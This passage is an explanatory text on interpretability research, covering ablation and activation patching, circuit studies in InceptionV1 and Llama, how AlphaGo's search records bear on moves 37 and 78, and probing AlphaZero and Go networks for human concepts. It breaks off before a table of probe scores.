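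Zero ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, which is the simplest choice but may be a value the neuron never takes. If the activation normally lies between 4 and 6, a zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training, and the resulting damage may reveal little about the neuron's usual role. Mean ablation instead uses the neuron's average activation over a data set, which removes information about the particular input while keeping the value in a normal range.

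Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from a different input. For example, a language model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The effect of patching between these inputs can be measured by how much it changes the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is".

1. Run the model on "The parents", record the measure and save every activation.
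2. Run it on "The parent" and record the measure again.
3. Run it on "The parent" once more, but overwrite one activation, or a group of them, with the values saved from "The parents".
4. Calculate how much of the difference this restores:

share restored = (patched − singular) / (plural − singular)

If the measure is +4 for the plural input and −4 for the singular, and copying activations from the plural run into the singular run raises it to +2, the copied activations restore 6/8, or 75%, of the difference. Because the two inputs differ only in grammatical number, the result concerns only that feature. Neurons that raise the probability of verbs in general should have similar activations in both runs, so swapping them would change little.

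Researchers can test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it, then ablating the circuit itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a score for each test. Write *m* for the measure, with the parts still working in brackets:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(everything) − *m*(nothing))

completeness = (*m*(everything else) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(everything) − *m*(nothing))

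A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, although the name "completeness" suggests that higher is better. Completeness is used to detect duplicate components that a circuit leaves out. For example, when the score for "cow" is the larger of 2*a* and 2*b*, a circuit that contains only the first neuron has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the second neuron produces the same score on its own.

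### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough study of a mechanism in a vision network examined InceptionV1's curve detectors, ten neurons in layer 3b. Cammarata and colleagues found in *Curve Detectors* that feature visualisation always produced curves for these neurons, even when the optimisation rewarded variety. But many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of them, 3b:379, showed clocks, so that neuron could have been detecting clocks instead.

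To find out what mattered in each photograph, the researchers calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the activation. Pictures synthesised from these contributions showed the curves in the photographs.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The images that activated 3b:379 strongly were reliably curves at the right orientation, but the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that he had missed, but weak activations could also have other causes.

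Photographs of curves also differ in colour, texture and subject, so the researchers drew curves and varied only the orientation and curvature. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. A clock detector would be unlikely to respond so strongly to a plain arc.

To check whether the neuron was detecting curvature or just any edge at the right angle, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. The neuron responded weakly when one of the lines matched part of its preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole corner resembled the curve. Its strongest activation rose with each step as they rounded the corner, so curvature itself matters. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

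Rotating a photograph of a curve lowered one neuron's activation while raising the next one's. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the ten neurons and the features Gorton found in the gaps between them as fragments of a single circular representation of orientation. Its method uses a group of directions that stays active for curves at every orientation, and the position on the circle gives the angle.

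### From weights to a hand-written copy

The experiments with drawings establish what the neurons respond to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains how the network computes the response. The previous layer contains less selective curve detectors, and a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each of these early detectors to each full curve detector. When both prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights form an arc, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or near zero. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along the arc.

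Suppose, using invented numbers, that the five cells on the arc each have a weight of +1 and the other 20 each have −0.5. A curve that activates the early detector in just those five cells gives a sum of 5. A straight line might activate it in three cells on the arc and two off it, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the sum.

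Features in the earlier layers are built in a similar way, as *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) summarises. Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes at particular angles, combine into rough line detectors. These combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which together form the full curve detectors.

Olah and Cammarata then tested their understanding of the algorithm by writing a small program that set about 50,000 weights from their rules, without copying the trained ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the resulting neurons with the originals on drawn curves and found that they approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. The new neurons handled variations in colour and texture less well. The comparison is between activations, so it does not measure how accurately InceptionV1 would classify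 photographs with the new neurons in place of its own.

The copy shows that the rules are enough to produce much of the neurons' behaviour. It can't rule out that the trained neurons also do something else, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. A few rules can account for so much because most neurons in the circuit are rotated versions of one another, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. Even so, Cammarata and colleagues, who had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance, expected to need a week for it and spent months.

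### Cars, dogs and mixed neurons

A neuron in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Olah and colleagues describe its weights as favouring windows at the top of the image region it covers and wheels at the bottom. The neuron's response therefore depends partly on how the parts are arranged. Looking at the images that activate it most strongly could not have established this.

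In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers take this as evidence of superposition, because the network had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed the feature with others. The weights show that the features are mixed, but not that a shortage of neurons caused the mixing.

Circuits are much harder to interpret when their neurons each respond to several different features. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) separates some of these connections by removing as many weights as possible while preserving a neuron's activations on a chosen set of images. One neuron responded to both terriers and metal cylinders, and its responses to the two kinds of image depended on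 separable sets of connections. When the researchers split all the images randomly into two halves, both halves needed the same connections. The difference suggests that the neuron combines two computations rather than detecting a shape that terriers and cylinders share.

InceptionV1 also has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Over three layers, each pathway suppresses the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. When Olah's group removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because it predicted such specific damage.

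### Removing neurons that respond to one class

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from image classifiers and found that those that responded to only one class mattered no more than the rest. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that removing a few neurons from a scene classifier selectively damaged its recognition of one class of scene.

Both results can hold because Morcos and colleagues measured the network's overall performance, while Bau and colleagues measured its accuracy for a particular class. Suppose a network recognises 365 equally common kinds of scene, and removing one neuron lowers its accuracy on ski resorts from 80% to 40% but affects nothing else. Overall accuracy falls by only 40/365, or about 0.11 percentage points. If removing a less selective neuron lowered accuracy by half a point in every class, overall accuracy would fall by 0.5 points. By the overall measure,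 the second neuron is more than four times as important, even though removing the first halves accuracy on ski resorts.

The groups also chose their neurons differently. Selectivity is a correlation between a neuron and a class, and later layers may make little use of a selective neuron. Bau and colleagues chose neurons by how much removing them harmed recognition of the class, which is a causal test. They also removed several neurons at once, which can reveal effects that single removals miss when neurons duplicate one another.

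Recognising a category usually involves far more of a network than a few neurons. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* pruned AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 categories. The median category needed 5% of the connections to keep 85% of its original score. AlexNet has tens of millions of weights, so even 5% is far too much for a person to read.

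A circuit can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced the activations of all features outside a proposed circuit with noise. The circuit then did about as badly as an equally large random set of features. Restoring the 3–4% of outside features with the highest activations brought the output nearly back to normal. When the researchers kept the random set instead of the circuit, restoring any number of outside features did not help. The circuit was therefore doing something that the other features could not, but it needed some of them to work.

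### Tracing circuits in language models

An attribution graph describes a language model's response to a single prompt. To build one, researchers train a second network to approximate the model's layers using sparse features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this network computes a layer's output from that layer's input, so its weights connect features in earlier layers to features in later ones. The graph shows the active features and how much each contributed to later ones.

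Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in 2025 to study how a model answers questions that take more than one step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas appeared between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, which the answer alone could not have confirmed. However, the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also describes an imperfect imitation of the model, so researchers still need to test its links in the original model.

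Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B rather than through an imitation of it. They studied how the model matches a verb to its subject in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where "does" is right and "do" is wrong. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, then used mean ablation to test the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. Circuits of about 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands for every token, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two.

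Earlier studies had concluded that neuron circuits were much larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices of method. The first was which values to study. Many studies had used the output of a whole layer of neurons, after the next weights had mixed the activations together. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was how to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer. A better estimate reduced the neuron circuits to the size of the feature circuits.

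The first change fits the earlier argument that the function *g* makes the neuron axes special, since *g* acts on the activations and not on the mixed output. But a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The scores show that 200 neurons control the choice of verb, but not what each one contributes. For the city-and-capital questions, the researchers did find small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

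In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to have simpler circuits by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to isolate the part that did each of a set of simple, hand-made tasks. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few connections that were easy to interpret.

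Making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models offered a better balance between the two. The researchers have not yet kept the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is far below the size of commercial models. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, their post about the work, mentions preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an ordinary one. The researchers mainly hope to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

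### Conditions that the successes share

The best-understood circuits perform a narrow task that researchers can measure with a single number, such as the activation of a curve detector or the preference for one verb form over another. The relevant inputs are also easy to generate. Orientation and curvature account for most of the variation that matters for a curve detector, as the position and angle of the road did for ALVINN. For grammar, researchers can generate sentences from templates, in which changing one noun from singular to plural changes the correct verb form and little else.

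A third advantage is that the circuits have few distinct parts. The curve circuit's many weights follow a few rules, and the circuit is only a few layers from the pixels. Gao and colleagues had to build this simplicity into their models, while Arora and colleagues found a small circuit in an ordinary model by choosing a simple task.

Some of these conditions are stricter than others. Arora and colleagues repeated their experiment without using matched sentences to find the circuits, and the activations still gave much smaller circuits than the layer outputs. But they still used the matched verb forms to score the results. An open-ended request for advice has no such pair of answers, so a researcher would first have to decide which difference in the output to explain.

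## What AlphaGo's records show about its moves

Explaining a move in the board game Go avoids this difficulty. The alternatives are the other legal moves, so the explanation is why the player preferred that move to those. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, kept several numbers about each move it considered. These numbers show a good deal about how AlphaGo arrived at its most surprising moves, but very little about why they were good.

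In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That allows roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, sequences of moves, so no computer can try them all.

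### Two networks and a search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version played Lee Sedol, so some of its settings may have differed.

AlphaGo's networks receive the board as 48 grids of numbers, much as a vision network receives a colour photograph as three. People chose what each grid represents. One marks the opponent's stones, eight record the number of liberties, and another marks moves that would win a ladder, a chase that can run across the board. These human concepts improved the policy network's predictions of human moves, from 47.6% correct with only four of the grids to 55.4% with all 48.

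The policy network is a 13-layer convolutional network that gives every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 28.4 million positions from an online Go server. They then trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. AlphaGo still played better when its search used the original, and Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the copy concentrates on one. The probabilities in AlphaGo's search therefore estimate how likely a strong human would be to play each move, rather than how likely the move is to win.

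The value network has a similar design but outputs a single number, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. The network learned to predict who won by training on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo had played against itself.

AlphaGo also estimates the winner by playing the game out to the end with a much simpler set of rules for choosing moves. These rules predict only 24.2% of human moves, but they take 2 microseconds to select a move, while the policy network takes 3 milliseconds.

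The tree search combines all these parts. It starts from the current position and runs many simulations, each of which follows one sequence of moves. At every step, the simulation picks the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *cP*(*a*)√*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the move's prior, the probability the policy network assigns to it. *n*(*a*) is how many times the search has visited the move, *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from the position, and *c* is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 5. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves a human might play and shrinks as the search visits them.

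When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways and takes the average:

½ × (value network's output) + ½ × (result of one playout, +1 or −1)

AlphaGo then updates the average value of every move along the path. Once its time is up, it plays the most visited move, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values are. If the most visited move doesn't also have the highest average value, it searches for longer.

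A calculation with invented numbers shows how the search can still examine a move that humans would hardly ever play. Suppose the search has made 10,000 visits from a position. One move has a prior of 0.3 and 5,000 visits, and another has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits.

bonus of the likely move = 5 × 0.3 × 100 / 5,001 ≈ 0.03

bonus of the unlikely move = 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05

If the search assigns the untried move about the same value as the likely move, it will now try the untried one. One visit halves that move's bonus to 0.025, so the search will select it again only if its value turned out to be at least 0.005 higher than the likely move's. If its average value stays 0.1 higher, the search will keep choosing it over the likely move and may eventually visit it more often, even though its tiny prior delayed the first visit.

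Silver and colleagues also ablated whole components of AlphaGo, measuring how strongly it played without them. On their rating scale, a player rated 230 points higher than its opponent wins 79% of games.

| Parts in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

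AlphaGo's strength therefore comes from both the value network and the playouts. But the ratings average over many games, so they don't show which part was responsible for a particular move.

### What the search records about a move

For a single move, AlphaGo can report the numbers that its search used.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Prior | How likely would a strong human be to play this move? |
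| Average value, separately for the value network and the playouts | How good are AlphaGo's chances after this move? |
| Visits | How much of the search went to this move and how much to its rivals? |
| Most visited continuation | What does AlphaGo expect both players to do next? |

Silver and colleagues published all of these records for one move in an informal game against Fan Hui. Fan did not play the reply AlphaGo expected, but in his commentary after the game he preferred it to his own move. This is only one example, and the researchers chose it, but it shows that the records can contain advice a professional finds useful. A person can also use the records to check whether the choice was close and whether the two kinds of evaluation agreed.

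### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016. At move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone. Players call this a shoulder hit, and they rarely play one so far from the edge. Fan Hui at first found the move odd, then beautiful.

Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". This figure is probably the policy network's prior. If so, AlphaGo wasn't imitating a human move, because the search had to find enough value in the shoulder hit to make up for the very small bonus the prior gave it. AlphaGo did estimate that people would be unlikely to play the move, but the formula uses this estimate only to decide where to search and does not reward a move for being surprising or original. *Wired*'s account, reposted as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016),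 goes further and describes the machine as knowing that the move would make no sense to people.

The records also include AlphaGo's estimate of who was winning. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo rated its chances of winning as high from about halfway through the game, when professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says that expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, while AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage for AlphaGo over the closing phase. The article concludes that move 37 did not win the game by itself, and suggests that only AlphaGo could now check the human opinions.

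In *From games to biology and beyond*, a retrospective for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) calls move 37 decisive. He writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and sees this as "incredible foresight". But the stone's later usefulness is weak evidence of foresight. AlphaGo chose all its later moves with that stone on the board, so it would tend to find moves that used it whether or not it had foreseen them. The continuation AlphaGo predicted at move 37 would be better evidence, but the retrospective does not include it. Even a high value for the position would not imply a plan, because the value network can rate a position highly without representing any particular sequence of moves.

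The retrospective also says that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. The comparison omits a difference that matters for explanation: anyone can check a matrix multiplication method with algebra, without knowing how the program found it, but checking a Go move this way would require working out the rest of the game.

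People have supplied their own reasons for the shoulder hit. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) connects it to AlphaGo's odd move 15, a peep (a threat to cut between two stones) that players usually make much later, and only after extending along the bottom of the board. In Kierulf's reading, AlphaGo added a stone at move 29, and move 37 then made all these stones work together. Go players want this sort of explanation because it relates the move to particular stones, but the records of the game can neither confirm nor refute it. One could test it by altering the earlier stones, running the search again, and checking whether the shoulder hit loses value relative to the other moves.

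AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides better evidence that the move was not a quirk of AlphaGo. It analysed the game with KataGo, Wu's open-source program, which learned by playing against itself and not from human games. KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. Two programs with different training therefore favoured the move, although this doesn't show why either did.

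### Move 78

In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a game-by-game account he wrote during the match, Hassabis (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black stones in the middle of the board. Commentators called the move brilliant and AlphaGo's reply at move 79 a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. Google put the chance of Lee's move being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

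AlphaGo probably made few visits to the wedge while choosing move 77, because it had given the move a low probability. But Silver and colleagues explain that after each move the search continues from the new position and keeps the results it already has for that position. Once the wedge was on the board, AlphaGo could use all its thinking time on the reply, so the wedge's low probability cannot by itself explain the mistake at move 79. Either the search explored the right reply too little or it misjudged the positions that followed. The right reply's visit count and average value would help to show which happened.

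Reports of the game suggest that misjudgement was at least part of the problem. WFDD, a public radio station, reported that AlphaGo had overestimated its chances because it misread the significance of Lee's move. During the game, Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87" (*Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, 2016). Move 87 came eight moves after the mistake the commentators identified. Both accounts can be right, since AlphaGo's estimate of its chances would drop only when its search reached the bad consequences. A sudden fall in the estimate therefore shows when the program detected trouble, which may be well after it made the error.

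It is unclear whether the wedge was objectively good. In a forum discussion started by apetresc (2016), *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, another player reported that two commentators could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly, but had also heard that Gu Li, a leading professional, called it a divine move. If the commentators were right, the move succeeded because AlphaGo answered it badly. Researchers have since beaten strong Go programs with deliberately unusual play, so such weaknesses are not unique to AlphaGo.

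### Thousands of evaluations and no single reason

In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games. According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016), Fan Hui wrote them with the top professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, and they include AlphaGo's assessments during play. The program could output its preferences and its chances of winning, but the three professional players had to discuss them in Go terms.

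It is hard to get reasons for a move from AlphaGo itself, partly because each move depends on so many evaluations. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 playouts per second for each processor thread on an empty board. At that speed, the 40 threads of the single-machine version would complete about 200,000 playouts in the five seconds it had per move in their tests. Suppose the search ranks one move first because its average value is 0.52 and the next-best move's is 0.50. That difference comes from thousands of positions that vary in many ways, and no single position explains the difference.

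Each evaluation is also only a number. The value network calculates more than 800,000 hidden activations for a position (12 layers of 192 channels, with 361 points per channel) and reduces them to one output. This output could be high because a black group is safe, because a white group is weak, or because of several small advantages together. The playout rules are easier to read because their weights belong to small patterns of stones that a person can look at. But the result of a playout is still a single number that depends on every move until the end of the game.

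The moves of a classical chess program are easier to explain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions with a handwritten formula with named terms, such as king safety. Programs of this kind use minimax search, which assumes that each side will play its best move. The score of a move is therefore the evaluation of a single position, the one at the end of the best line for both sides. A person can play through that line and print the value of each term. To use invented numbers, the score might be an advantage of 0.7 of a pawn, of which 0.5 comes from a safer king and 0.2 from better-placed pieces.

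This still explains only part of the choice. The line is best only because the search found an answer to every attempt by either side to improve on it, and there are too many of these for anyone to follow. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person reading one position a second would need more than six years to get through one second of its work. The program may also reject a natural-looking move because of a refutation deep in the search tree, with no general principle behind it.

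Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. They suggest that choosing positions more selectively and evaluating them more precisely may be closer to how people play. But both the selection and the evaluation depend on the networks' weights, so although there is less search to follow, more of what determines each move is in evaluations that nobody can read.

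### Winning by any margin

Human explanations of a Go move often assume a purpose, such as gaining territory or attacking a weak group. AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning. Irpan (2016) used this to explain moves in the second game that seemed to give points away, since a game program maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin. In a made-up example, one move wins by one point in 95% of games and another wins by 20 points in 90%. AlphaGo would choose the first, although a commentator counting territory would see a loss of 19 points.

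In *Four More Games*, written after the first game, Kierulf discusses AlphaGo's move 80, which a professional had called slack. He wonders whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and played the move to remove possibilities that Lee could exploit later, and he says he would love to see its evaluation. A high estimated chance of winning before the move would fit his explanation better than a low one, but it would also fit a careless move in a position that was already won. To tell these apart, he would need to know how the alternative moves scored. Even if move 80 scored higher, that would not show that AlphaGo chose it because it removed those possibilities.

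The objective also affected what the value network could learn, because its training included no information about why a player had won. Wu explains that a network that receives only the final result has to "guess" which aspect of the position caused a loss. He therefore trained KataGo to also predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. The extra outputs sped up training, as he intended, and they also make KataGo's evaluations easier to interpret. Someone could compare its ownership predictions before and after the shoulder hit to see where KataGo predicts Black will gain.

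Such a map would partly answer the question about move 37 that AlphaGo's records leave open. It would show the result the network expected, but not why the network expected it. KataGo calculates ownership and the chance of winning as separate outputs, so a change in the ownership map does not necessarily cause a change in the estimated chance of winning.

### No words for the hidden layers

Go players have a large vocabulary for describing positions at a level between individual stones and the game's result. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) gives examples ranging from "eyes", empty points surrounded by stones of one colour, to "sente", which describes having influence or the initiative. Some of these terms have no precise definition, yet players use them to teach one another and explain moves.

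As in any trained network, nobody assigned meanings to AlphaGo's hidden channels. Its hidden layers might represent eyes and sente much as a professional does, or they might divide the board in ways that no player has a word for. The records of a game would look the same in either case, because they contain only the search's inputs and outputs. Tomlin and colleagues note that earlier work on Go programs had studied the programs' moves rather than the computations that produced them. Researchers have to examine the activations themselves to find out whether the hidden layers contain concepts that players would recognise, as they have done with chess concepts in AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors.

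## Experiments on the internal representations of game-playing networks

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it is a better test than AlphaGo of whether a strong network develops concepts that players would recognise. AlphaGo had trained on human games, and its inputs included human concepts such as liberties, so finding those concepts in its hidden layers would not be surprising. Researchers usually look for such concepts with probes.

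### Probing for a king in check

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents that the player to move is in check. She collects positions, half of them with the king in check, runs each through the network and records the layer's activations *z*. She then trains a list of weights *w* and a bias *b* so that

probability of check = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network's own weights stay fixed. Finally, she tests the probe on new positions. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, scored such probes as 2 × accuracy − 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

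A probe's high score in detecting check is weak evidence on its own, because the positions of the pieces on the raw board already determine whether the king is in check. Researchers need to test whether the network has represented the answer in a form that a weighted sum of its activations can recover.

On a board with only two files (columns), one king and one enemy rook, the king is in check when both pieces are on the same file. The variable *k* is 0 if the king is on the left file and 1 if it is on the right, and *r* is defined the same way for the rook. The last two columns of the table show two hidden neurons.

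| King | Rook | In check? | ReLU(*k* + *r* − 1) | ReLU(1 − *k* − *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Left | Right | No | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Left | No | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Yes | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of *k* and *r* can get all four rows right. For any weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and bias *b*, the outputs for the two "yes" rows add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, and so do the outputs for the two "no" rows. The "yes" outputs therefore can't both be positive while the "no" outputs are both negative. But the outputs of the two hidden neurons add up to 1 when the king is in check and 0 when it is not, so a probe can easily read the answer from them.

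Researchers who probe a hidden layer for a concept also train the same kind of probe on the raw board. If the probe scores higher on the hidden layer, the network's processing has made the concept easier to read. They also need a probe on an untrained network, because random neurons can be useful by accident. For instance, in a simplified case where a rook on file *r* gives check whenever it shares the king's file *k*, ReLU(*k* − *r*) and ReLU(*r* − *k*) add up to 0 when there is check and at least 1 when there isn't. A probe could therefore read check from these two neurons even in an untrained network. The AlphaZero layers that McGrath and colleagues studied have 16,384 activations each, which gives a probe many such accidental combinations to use.

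For many concepts, AlphaZero's scores were low on both controls. The score for check rose over the first few layers of the trained network, as one would expect from its design. Each filter covers only 3 by 3 squares, so information about a distant bishop takes several layers to reach the king's square.

### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe measures correlation, so it would detect grass equally well from either of the two neurons in the earlier example, although only one affected the score for "cow". A probe may also detect something that often occurs with the concept instead of the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two.

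Changing the activations and watching the output would test whether the network uses the concept, but they point out two difficulties. Chess concepts are entangled, so changing one often changes others. The altered activations may also be ones that no real position would produce, as with zero ablation.

A low score is not conclusive either. The probes included a weight penalty that favoured using few activations. Suppose a channel marks the square of the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it. A penalised probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, and so miss capturable queens elsewhere.

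### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from 100,000 human games. Many of their concepts, including king safety, mobility and threats, came from the handwritten evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They probed each of the network's 20 blocks (pairs of convolutional layers) at many points during a million training steps.

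Probe scores for many concepts stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, they typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps on, a probe on the tenth block accounted for more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall evaluation, although AlphaZero had never trained on Stockfish's evaluations or on human games.

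Some concepts did not fit this pattern. Probes did poorly on several involving pawns. For threats and for the difference in pieces, scores peaked in an early block and then fell, perhaps because the network used this information for other calculations and then discarded it. Someone who examined only the last layer would have missed this information. But the score for whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move kept rising through the network, which suggests that the network calculates some consequences of the opponent's next move without the search.

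McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. A difference in how the two programs search may explain this. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network accounts for the next capture.

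"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also tried to predict the network's estimate of who would win from human chess concepts alone. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, became important first, while king safety and mobility contributed substantially only from about 32,000 training steps. When the prediction used only the number of pieces of each type, the weights approached the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth much more than a bishop.

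Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, described a similar order before he saw the other results. He based this on games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material and that the one from 32,000 had a solid one. Later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king. According to the journal article, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step one.

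A second training run produced the concepts in much the same way, but separate runs did not always prefer the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. One trained network gave them probabilities of 92.8% and 2.0%, and another gave them 5.5% and 89.2%. A list of the concepts in a network may therefore not be enough to predict its choice, at least between moves of similar quality.

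### Looking without a list of concepts

Probes can find only what someone thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which resembles a sparse autoencoder in that it rewrites activations as a sum of learned patterns. For each square of the board, it approximates the 256 activations as

*z* ≈ ω₁*f*₁ + ω₂*f*₂ + … + ω₃₆*f*₃₆

where the patterns *f* are the same for every square and position, the strengths ω vary, and neither may be negative. Drawing the strengths of one pattern on the board shows where it is active.

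Some patterns were easy to interpret. One in the first block marked squares that a piece could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally. One in the third block seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

Most of the patterns in later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues may have chosen the wrong number of patterns to extract, or activations in later blocks may no longer correspond to the squares they line up with. Some patterns may be too complicated to understand without first understanding the earlier blocks. The researchers checked their interpretations against randomly chosen positions but did not test them by changing the input.

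The probe results also suggest that researchers understand the second half of the network, which is closest to the choice of move, less well than the first. Most probe scores level off after the tenth block, so the later blocks must be selecting moves or calculating things that were not probed.

### Go terms in players' comments

Many Go terms, unlike check in chess, have no known reliable rule that a program could use to detect them. Tomlin and colleagues therefore used comments from a website where volunteers reviewed other players' games. They collected 10,000 games and used the 9,524 played on a full-size board, which had 458,182 comments. For each position, they used probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment contained a particular word.

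They studied two networks. One learned to imitate players from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning and resembles AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that trained without human games. The score in the table is the chance that a probe gives a higher value to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

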